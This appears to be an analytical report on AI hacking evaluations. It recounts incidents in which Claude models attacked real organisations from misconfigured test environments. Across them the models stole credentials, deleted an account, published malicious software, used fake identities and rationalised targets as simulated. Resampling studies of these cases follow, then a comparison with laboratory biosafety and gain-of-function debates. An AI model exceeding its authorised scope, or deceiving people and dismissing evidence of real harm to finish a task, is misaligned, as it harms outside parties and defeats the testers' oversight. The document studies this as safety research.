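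A false statement in the prompt needn't lead to harm, because a model that reaches real systems will see signs that they are real. As a made-up example, a model might start out 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, then see five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that it is on the real internet would rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of about 71%. In practice, the evidence may be weaker, because testers deliberately make their simulations realistic.

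How sure a model needs to be also depends on the stakes. It should hold back if

chance that the target is real × harm to a real target > value of solving the task

If attacking a real company would do 1,000 times as much harm as solving an exercise is worth, even a 5% chance that the company is real makes the expected harm 50 times the benefit. A model can go wrong by misjudging that chance or by caring too little about the harm. Anthropic eventually concluded that its models had done both.

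### Four incidents in one partner's tests

Between January and July 2026, four Claude models attacked real organisations from Irregular's misconfigured test environments. The prompts said Claude had no internet access. In three of the incidents, the model turned to a real target after losing or failing to break into its intended one.

In the earliest case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it. The command to end the task failed because of a fault in Anthropic's set-up, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It also found a machine belonging to another organisation, took control of it with a password it found there, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model ran out of tokens.

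Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. It noted in its reasoning that the website was real, then downloaded user data and deleted an account. In three other runs, it attacked the same company. It recognised every time that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

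Mythos 5 decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programs are installed, because it expected the fictional company's systems to install it. To register an account, it took hundreds of actions to look for a usable email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dropped this objection, partly because the systems it saw gave the date as 2026, which it took as proof that the situation was staged. Fifteen real systems installed the software before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter its owner's live database.

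An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut the target down after 24 hours. The model used roughly 50,000 tokens checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets, assumed its neighbours on the network were other competitors' exercises, and broke into one organisation's systems. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

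| Model | What it took the target for | Did it notice that the target was real? | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Part of the exercise | It briefly considered that the target might be unrelated | No, though it tried to end the task eight times |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Yes | No |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | It considered this and dismissed it | No |
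| Research model | Part of a replica of the internet | Yes, late in the run | Yes |

Only Mythos 5 and the research model believed, or at least wrote, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 version never described its surroundings that way, and that Opus 4.7 recognized it had reached a real website. All four models assumed that whatever they could reach was part of the exercise. The premise is therefore too narrow if it covers only false claims about reality, because a test can also remove restraint by making an attack on a real target seem permitted.

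### Anthropic's two readings

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they concluded, "arguably reasonably", that what they found was simulated. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, had stopped without being prompted. But it wrote that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

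By the end of August, Anthropic had named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, though it still thought the set-up had contributed. In its September assessment, Anthropic stood by both findings, calling the faults biased reasoning and recklessness, but withdrew part of the July account. It now says it should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

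Resampling experiments did much to change the model's belief about whether its target was real. In these experiments, researchers stop a recorded run at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen, and let it continue many times from there. A second Claude model makes up the responses to the first model's actions, so nothing reaches the internet. If a model attacks because it thinks the target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often.

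When researchers added signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Its actions changed only when the researchers inserted an unmistakable statement that the machine was live on the public internet. The model then never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the software.

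Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the original run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so only three times during the run, or after about 1% of its actions. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the copies had not read a prompt denying internet access, which would make even a careful reasoner harder to convince. A stronger criticism of Mythos 5 is that it became less willing to acknowledge possible harm as the evidence of a real system grew. When researchers paused the run shortly after the model had chosen its plan and asked about real effects, it acknowledged them in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero.

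Part of that decline may come from compaction. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The answers changed abruptly after each of the two compactions, and after the second the model became more willing to acknowledge harm again. The details the summaries happened to include may have affected the answers as much as any bias.

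The model's answers when challenged are harder to explain away. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called that estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. In cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, the same challenge led it to declare that its surroundings were certainly simulated 56% of the time, and to stop or scale back only 7% of the time. The model changed its estimate to fit its plan. Given the stakes in the example above, even a 1% chance that the target was real would have been reason enough to stop.

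### What made the other models stop

Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that access was not permitted than to evidence that the company was real. In the unedited replays, it continued to interact with the real company's site about 69% of the time. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked the model directly whether it was authorised, it said yes three quarters of the time. But when the researchers asked who had given permission and whether that covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had no permission.

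The research model's decision to stop was largely luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had backed away, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 90% chance of stopping within 400 actions. If its decisions depended heavily on one another, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but either way the July report's reassurance about this model was premature.

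The same model stopped in every replay when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. It also quit in every replay after Anthropic added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, using the command within four turns of finding its target gone. The Opus 4.6 version had looked for such an exit and found it broken. Both cases suggest a working way to quit might have prevented the harm, whatever the models believed about their surroundings.

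Instructions also quickly became less effective. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Turns between reminder and action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also saw it in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. It matters for test design because a rule at the top of the prompt may be hundreds of turns old when the model first encounters a real system.

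Resampling relies on edits and invented responses that can't fully reproduce the original environment. When a replay begins in the middle of an attack, the model may continue the attack partly because the record already contains bad behaviour. AI graders classified most of the outputs, and people could check only some. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between edited and unedited replays more than any single rate. Its main finding about Mythos 5 is such a comparison, so it is better supported than the 5.5% rate for the research model.

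Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and for 44 of these the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. The translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model doubted its own account. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The investigation is initially set for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

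### AISI's replay of its own incident

Mythos 5 had less of an excuse in the July test at AISI, because the prompt listed the permitted networks and did not deny internet access. It still called the software maintainers it was deceiving "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested how much it would take to change the model's behaviour. They took the compaction summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim". They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. In some trials the model continued its task for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the results of its actions. In others the researchers asked it about the maintainer.

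After about four statements had been added, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But the statements had no effect on what it did. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, so the true rate in this set-up is probably at least 89%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 trials. The order therefore worked much better than the factual statements, though 12% is a high rate for disobeying such an order.

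"Continuing" here includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that instructions about scope would normally appear in the prompt, not in a summary of earlier work. The model might have taken them more seriously in the prompt.

Timing probably explains much of why AISI's replay differed from Anthropic's, in which a single plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. Anthropic's statement appeared immediately before the next action, when the model had not yet done anything harmful or was only about to commit to its plan. AISI's statements were in a summary, and the model was already about to submit malicious code. If a reminder loses half its effect within two turns, facts in a summary may do little to stop an attack that is well under way.

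The reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. One of the most common was that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants showed the maintainer must be an AI agent or a planted character, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 also argued that the target couldn't be an outsider, because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on one. That assumes the attack was authorised, which was the point in question.

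Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Less capable Claude models also made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they inferred this without access to the training process.

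Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 was the exception. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

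Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident the same day. It called Mythos 5's use of invented identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This was much stronger language than it had used in July, when it described its own incidents mainly as mistakes in the test set-up. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for independent review.

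### Better models, or models that recognise a test

Replays begin with somebody else's transcript or a half-finished attack, so both organisations also ran simulated tests in which the model started from the beginning. In its capture-the-flag task, Anthropic counted runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

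| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 0% |

Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst by a wide margin, but their rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Anthropic counted a broader range of acts and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them. Because the gap is so large, none of these figures should be treated as a fixed property of a model, and the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

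Low rates also have different causes. When Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra held back in AISI's scenarios, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because a more capable model that reasoned the same way might have overcome the obstacles.

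In every harmful run in Anthropic's test, the model treated something as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Whatever the model judged to be fake was fake, because Anthropic had simulated everything. It is therefore hard to tell from a simulated test whether a model has seen through the simulation or would have called a real target fake too. GPT-6 Astra's result is especially hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

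The two organisations also disagree about why newer Claude models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. AISI found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. They may have behaved well because they knew what the testers were looking for.

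Anthropic's best evidence for the training explanation comes from a version of Mythos 5 that it trained differently. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had early versions of these tasks while training Mythos 5 but didn't use them for the released model, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version trained without them more usable. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

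To test the effect, the researchers resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a larger set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the retrained version about 2.8. The released and retrained versions both started from that checkpoint, so the difference between them is probably due to the training. But the extra tasks might also have taught the model to recognise when someone was testing its restraint, so the experiment doesn't settle the dispute.

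### Cause, excuse or existing fault

The framing of the test was a large part of the cause for Opus 4.7 and the research model. Opus 4.7 stopped when it had clear notice that it lacked permission, and the research model stopped when it stated in its reasoning that the target was real. A prompt listing the permitted systems might well have prevented both incidents. The models' fault was that they failed to check. Opus 4.7 questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, so it would be a poor model to trust with any job whose limits are unclear.

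For Mythos 5, the framing looks more like an excuse. Strong evidence changed what it wrote about its target but not what it did, and it gave a similar justification in AISI's tests without being told the false statement about the internet. If the framing were the whole cause, removing it should have stopped the attack, but the attack rate did not change when AISI's 16 statements removed it about as thoroughly as facts can.

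The underlying fault also appears outside hacking tests, since Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in simulations of ordinary software work too. Training may have encouraged the habit. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Those episodes were simulated, like much of a model's training, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. Models are also normally used after their training data ends, so a correct date can look like evidence that a situation is staged.

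Models sometimes think they are in a simulation during real work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for its internal use. Most of these cases presumably do no harm, because most work gives a model no reason to deceive or attack anyone. When Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its released models, including Mythos 5, attacked, so even an impossible task with a simulation as an excuse is not always enough to make a model attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

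A test that tells a model to attack and misdescribes the model's surroundings does make harm more likely in each run, but this supports the claim about testing less than it first appears to. Developers can correct the description without making the test less informative about hacking ability, and correcting it would not have fixed the problem with Mythos 5. After release, a user can deliberately give the same false description by telling the model that a real company is part of an exercise. Classifiers would probably block such a request on a generally available Claude model, but the invited users of Mythos 5 work without them.

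## How laboratories handle a pathogen nobody has characterised

Critics of the GPT-4 tests said in 2023 that nobody would treat a newly discovered pathogen the way ARC had treated the model. METR has pointed out that laboratories secure dangerous pathogens long before the research leads to any product. Biologists have both written rules for pathogens they don't yet understand and decades of accident records. If an unknown pathogen is most dangerous when scientists first study it, the accident records should show it.

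### The agent and the procedure

Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups. *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter in the fifth edition of the US manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), defines them. Group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents do, but the disease is rarely serious and doctors can often prevent or treat it. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, for which there may be a treatment. Group 4 agents also cause serious or lethal disease, but there is usually no treatment, and they pose a high risk to the community as well as to the person who handles them.

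Laboratories have their own scale of four biosafety levels (BSLs), each adding precautions to the one below. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) describes the levels in the manual's sixth edition.

| Level | Agents | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-characterised agents that don't consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Gloves, hand-washing, no food or drink |
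| BSL-2 | Agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access; a ventilated safety cabinet for anything that may splash or form a mist |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | All live material in cabinets; two self-closing doors; air that flows into the room |
| BSL-4 | Agents of frequently fatal disease with no vaccine or treatment, and related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown | Air-supplied suits, airlocks, a sealed inner shell, a shower on the way out |

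Laboratories can't start an uncharacterised agent at BSL-1, because that level is only for well-characterised agents. BSL-4 explicitly includes some agents because of what scientists don't know about them.

The World Health Organization (WHO) *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) explains that risk depends on the agent, what people do with it and how competent they are, so a Group 3 agent does not always belong in a BSL-3 laboratory. In WHO's example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. WHO found that people so often made the mistake of matching the two scales that it stopped organising its manual around them. It now groups precautions into core requirements for all work, heightened control measures for riskier work, and maximum containment measures for the very few activities that could end in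 catastrophe.

The same manual shows how much the procedure matters by varying it while keeping the agent roughly the same. In the examples below, the agent spreads through the air, infects people at a low dose and responds to treatment.

| Procedure | Risk without precautions | Added precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sputum sample | Very low | None beyond the core | Very low |
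| Sputum smear under a microscope | Low | None beyond the core | Very low |
| Growing the agent on solid media to test antibiotics | Medium | Respirators, for example | Low |
| Growing less than 50 millilitres in liquid | High | Safety cabinet, for example | Low to medium |
| Growing more than 10 litres to expose animals through the air | High | Cabinet and respirators, for example | Medium |

According to BMBL's chapter, a device that breaks up cells with sound waves releases about 200 times as much airborne material when a hurried worker runs it with maximum aeration as when a careful worker keeps aeration to a minimum.

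OpenAI found that a different prompt and scaffold can cut out-of-scope compromises a hundredfold. This is the same kind of result, since the model and the task stayed the same. The argument about testing often confuses hazards from the agent with hazards from the procedure. Its first premise, that nobody knows what the model can do, concerns the agent. Elicitation, missing safeguards and the wording of the task are parts of the procedure, and the tester chooses them.

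### Provisional containment

Laboratory staff who receive an unknown pathogen first collect whatever information exists. WHO suggests asking for the patient's medical data, the severity of the outbreak, the suspected route of transmission and the place the sample came from. Until they have this information, staff treat all the material as infectious.

Laboratories next assume a higher hazard than the evidence strictly supports, usually by comparing the pathogen to a relative. Florida State University's *BSL-4* guidance, for example, assigns agents that closely resemble a BSL-4 agent to the same level until there are enough data to decide whether work should continue there or move to a lower level. BMBL's chapter has a more general rule, which is to consider extra safeguards until more data are available.

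Laboratory practice is less drastic than the critics of the GPT-4 tests implied. Laboratories don't send every unidentified sample to BSL-4, and hospitals could hardly function if they did. WHO advises "a cautious approach" to unknown specimens. Laboratories assume the worst when they have some reason to, such as the pathogen being related to a dangerous one.

Staff then look for the least dangerous procedure that will answer their question. WHO's first option is to remove the hazard by inactivating the agent or replacing it with a harmless surrogate. If that would defeat the purpose, staff can use a weakened strain, a smaller volume or a lower concentration. They can also choose a safer method, such as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a stretch of the agent's genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR works on an inactivated agent, whereas culturing requires growing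 the live agent.

After choosing precautions, the laboratory estimates the risk that remains. If the risk is still too high, the laboratory adds precautions or doesn't do the work. WHO wants it to be clear who has the authority to accept the remaining risk. It also warns against raising the acceptable level of risk to save money: "Resources must be made available or work should not proceed."

Finally, the laboratory repeats the risk assessment whenever it learns something new about the pathogen, changes its staff, procedures or equipment, or has an incident that could have caused harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, staff would have had to restart the risk assessment after the alert of 27 June 2026 about agents probing OpenAI's research network.

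More containment isn't always safer. BMBL's chapter notes that staff may get around safeguards they find needlessly burdensome, and WHO points out that extra layers of protective clothing make people clumsier and can be hard to take off without contamination. The provisional level is a compromise, and how well it works depends on the accuracy of the first guess about which known agent the new one resembles.

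### SARS-CoV-2 in early 2020

Health agencies applied these rules to the virus that causes COVID-19 within weeks of its discovery. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020) on 2 February. The document opened with the caveat that nobody fully understood how the virus caused disease or spread. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020) followed on 12 February. Neither assigned the virus a single biosafety level, because both had to cover hospitals that needed to test patients immediately and research institutes that wanted to grow the virus.

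| Work | CDC, 2 February | WHO, 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on inactivated samples or extracted genetic material | BSL-2 | BSL-2 |
| Opening, diluting or extracting from patient samples that may be infectious | BSL-2, in a safety cabinet | BSL-2, in a safety cabinet |
| Growing the virus | BSL-3 | BSL-3 |
| Infecting animals to recover or study the virus | | BSL-3 |

Both organisations distinguished diagnostic testing, which handles roughly what came out of the patient and soon inactivates it, from culture, which produces live virus at high concentration. WHO required inward airflow, filtered exhaust air and protective clothing for culture, and told laboratories that couldn't comply to consider sending their samples elsewhere.

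WHO also reasoned from related viruses when recommending disinfectants. Little was known about which ones would kill the new virus, but its genes were similar to those of the MERS coronavirus, so WHO recommended products that work on viruses with the same kind of outer envelope. Neither organisation required BSL-4 for culture, even though no vaccine yet existed, because they judged that knowledge of earlier coronaviruses was enough to start one level lower.

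CDC revised its guidance on 10 February, eight days after the first version, specifying among other changes that safety cabinets must be certified. In May, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) added recommendations for rapid tests done where patients receive care. So a clinic, a hospital laboratory and a BSL-3 facility could all handle the same virus on the same day with different precautions.

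AI evaluators can sometimes make a similar choice. Bowen and colleagues measured dangerous chemical knowledge with questions harmless enough to ask with every safeguard on, which is rather like running PCR on a dead sample. A hacking test in which the model must carry out a whole attack is closer to growing a culture. The tester learns more from it but needs much stronger containment, yet AISI ran its July test with open internet access.

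### What went wrong, and what people knew

In August 1967, laboratory workers in Marburg, Frankfurt and Belgrade fell ill with a disease no one recognised. They had been handling African green monkeys from Uganda, whose kidney cells were used to make polio vaccine. *Forty-Five Years of Marburg Virus Research* reports 31 patients, of whom 25 caught the disease at its source and six from other people. Seven died, and doctors later identified one more case. Scientists in Marburg and Hamburg isolated and identified the virus in less than three months.

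The Marburg virus was completely unknown, so the outbreak is strong evidence that not knowing about a pathogen can be deadly. But the workers were obtaining kidney cells from animals they thought suitable, not investigating a dangerous agent, and had no reason to set up containment for a deadly virus. The nearest equivalent for AI would be ordinary use of a model with a dangerous ability that its tests had missed.

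Afterwards, scientists studied the virus deliberately, under whatever containment they could find. *Etymologia* (Henry and Murphy, 2017) describes how CDC borrowed a mobile laboratory from the National Institutes of Health and set it up in its car park. The laboratory provided roughly BSL-2+ containment by today's standards, well short of the BSL-4 that Marburg virus now requires. According to *In Memoriam* (Calisher, Murphy and Monath, 2014), an obituary of the CDC virologist Robert Kissling, the main safety feature was that only Kissling and two others, both experienced with dangerous pathogens, would be at risk.

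Lassa fever fits the claim about testing much better. In 1969, virologists at Yale received samples from missionary nurses who had fallen ill in Nigeria. Two of the three had died, so the virologists knew they had something deadly, but the virus was new. Jordi Casals became severely ill while studying it and recovered after doctors gave him plasma from the surviving nurse. Later that year Juan Roman, a Yale technician who had not worked with the virus, died of it. Calisher and colleagues record that the early work stopped after these two infections and that all the virus stocks went to the CDC, which by then had a permanent laboratory with sealed glove cabinets.

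Scientists had known the SARS virus for months before the laboratory infections. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* reports 13 laboratory-linked infections after the epidemic ended in July 2003, six in people exposed at work and seven in contacts of one of those six.

The first was in Singapore, where a student caught SARS in August 2003 from a contaminated sample of West Nile virus. In December, a scientist in Taiwan found a leaking waste bag shortly before he was due to fly to a conference. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, he was in a hurry, disinfected the spill inadequately and didn't wear proper protection. WHO investigators found shifts of 12 to 14 hours and no procedure for reporting incidents. He exposed passengers and airline staff on his trip, and 74 of his contacts were quarantined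 by WHO's count, or 95 by earlier reports.

The Beijing outbreak of 2004 was the worst. Officials first counted nine cases, one of them fatal, and later found two more from February. Some researchers at the National Institute of Virology had been working with both live and inactivated virus. In May, WHO reported in *China's latest SARS outbreak has been contained, but biosafety concerns remain* (2004) that investigators had not found a single source of infection or a single error. Chinese investigators later blamed virus that staff had taken out of high containment, believing it was inactivated.

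The anthrax exposure at CDC in June 2014 was the same kind of mistake with one of the best-studied bacteria. Staff in a high-containment laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them, checked for growth after 24 hours, saw none and sent the material to laboratories with fewer precautions. Days later, a colleague noticed growth on plates that had stayed in the incubator by chance. CDC first announced that about 75 staff might have been exposed, though none fell ill. The acid method came from work on *Brucella*, which doesn't form the tough spores that anthrax does. CDC's review also concluded that a harmless strain would have worked for the experiment.

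| Accident | Reported harm | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Marburg, 1967 | 31 cases and 7 deaths, plus a case found later | Agent unknown and unsuspected |
| Lassa at Yale, 1969 | 2 cases, 1 death | New virus under study, known to be deadly |
| SARS in Singapore, 2003 | 1 case | Known virus, in a sample that staff thought held another |
| SARS in Taiwan, 2003 | 1 case | Known virus, mishandled |
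| SARS in Beijing, 2004 | 11 cases, 1 death | Known virus, probably believed inactive |
| Anthrax at CDC, 2014 | About 75 people possibly exposed, none ill | Known bacterium, wrongly believed inactive |

Only the Lassa case clearly supports the claim that characterising an unknown agent is dangerous in itself. The Marburg case shows that an unknown agent can be dangerous when nobody is testing it. In the other four cases, scientists knew the agent well, and somebody either broke a rule or was wrong about what was in a container.

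Accident counts can't show which kind of work is riskier, however. Laboratories handle known agents far more often than new ones, and BMBL's chapter warns that a large number of reported infections may reflect frequent use as much as high risk. Nobody can calculate accident rates without knowing how many experiments laboratories ran with each kind of agent. The unknown agents account for eight of the nine deaths in the table, but six accidents are too few to conclude much from, and Marburg and Lassa viruses are deadly even to people who know what they are handling.

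In most of these accidents, as in Anthropic's incidents, people relied on a safeguard without checking it for long enough. Anthropic believed that Irregular's test environments had no connection to the internet, much as CDC staff believed that their anthrax was dead. Better knowledge of anthrax would not by itself have shown that this batch was alive. The sixth edition of the US manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL)*, has a new appendix on inactivation and verification.

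SARS also allows a rough comparison between laboratory accidents and wider spread. The epidemic caused more than 8,000 cases and 774 deaths, while later laboratory infections led to 13 cases and one death. The laboratory's share of the risk was tiny on the lifetime reading of "riskiest", but not on the worst-case reading, because any one of those infections might have restarted an epidemic that had ended.

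### Experiments that make the agent more dangerous

Ordinary characterisation measures a hazard that already exists, but some experiments may create a new one. Biologists have argued for years about these experiments, known as gain-of-function research.

BMBL's chapter cites several teams whose engineered agents turned out to be unexpectedly virulent. In the best-known case, in 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a gene to mousepox virus and produced a strain that killed mice with natural resistance to the original. For the new coronavirus in 2020, WHO asked for a specific risk assessment before three kinds of experiment: infecting the same cells with different coronaviruses, growing the virus in the presence of antiviral drugs, and deliberately changing its genes. The first two could unintentionally produce a more dangerous virus through mixing or selection.

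The public dispute began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu until it could pass between ferrets through the air. Supporters said the experiments showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which some experts had doubted, and gave health authorities mutations to look for in wild viruses. They argued that because new mutations constantly arise in nature, it is better to find the dangerous ones first in a secure laboratory.

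Opponents replied that the particular virus might never have arisen in nature, so the experiment could cause the pandemic it was meant to prevent. They also doubted the benefits, because surveillance of wild viruses was patchy, the same mutation could have different effects in different strains, and safer methods could answer many of the same questions. Once the results were public, they argued, laboratories with weaker precautions could repeat the work.

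The two sides disagreed widely about the size of the risk. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby used past rates of laboratory infection to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did such work. They multiplied this by the deaths a flu pandemic might cause to get an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied that average rates did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra barriers and vaccinated staff, and calculated a risk so small that one would expect to wait billions of years for a pandemic. The gap is much larger than the one between AISI's and Anthropic's incident rates, but it arose for a similar reason, since each side based its estimate on a different set of past work.

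The US government paused new funding for some of this research in October 2014, a few months after the anthrax exposure and other accidents in federal laboratories. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the risks and benefits of proposed studies before funding them. In May 2025, the White House ordered another suspension while officials wrote stricter rules.

Most elicitation isn't gain-of-function research in this sense, because a better prompt or a longer run brings out what the model can already do. Further training, such as OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, is a closer match. A helpful-only model falls somewhere between. It need not be more capable than the ordinary version, but it lacks a defence, rather like a drug-resistant strain of a virus.

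Much of the dispute is about whether the hazard would have arisen anyway, and on this point the case for testing is often stronger in AI than in virology. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, as with gpt-oss, the experiment only brings forward a hazard that the release would create. H5N1, by contrast, might have circulated for another century without acquiring the right mutations. But for a closed model that nobody plans to release, the opponents' argument applies almost fully.

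It is also harder to show that results lead to action in gain-of-function research than in AI testing. Knowing which mutations matter helps only if someone finds them in wild birds and responds. An AI evaluator can give results directly to the developer, who can strengthen the model's safeguards before release.

### How far the comparison holds

A biologist with a new virus and an evaluator with a new model must both choose containment before they have the facts to justify the choice. It is reasonable for both to make that containment provisional. The evaluator could treat the new model as at least as dangerous as its most capable relative, begin with the safest informative test, and allow more access only as results come in.

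However, a small test is less informative for a model than for a virus. A tiny sample of a virus has the same genome as a large vat of it, but a model's apparent ability depends on how much computing time it gets. A cautious one-hour test of GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest practice network might therefore have found nothing. Small, short runs are safer, but a tester who used them to choose the containment for the full test could set it too low.

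Related AI models are also less reliable guides to a new model than related viruses are to a new virus. Coronaviruses share most of their basic biology, so WHO could guess which disinfectant would work. Someone who assigned GPT-6 Astra to the same containment level as GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved that practice network, would have been wrong about the property that mattered most for containment.

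Models are easier to handle than viruses in some ways. Staff can stop every run at once, as AISI did within an hour of its alert, whereas a laboratory can't switch off an infection in a researcher who has gone home. A model also leaves a written record. Anthropic could go back through its logs, find an incident from seven months earlier and replay it from any point with one detail changed, which biologists can't do with an outbreak. Laboratory infections can be harder to trace. Investigators did not trace the Beijing outbreak to a single error at the time, and BMBL's chapter estimates that easily noticed routes, such as needle injuries, spills and bites, account for less than a fifth of reported laboratory infections.

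But stopping the runs helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and it doesn't undo what the model has already done. Material that agents left on OpenAI's package service helped other agents break in again days after the Hugging Face attack. Testers can also run thousands of identical agents and delete them afterwards, but a single leak of the weights, like a single escape of a virus, is enough to let a thief make as many copies as he has computers to run them on.

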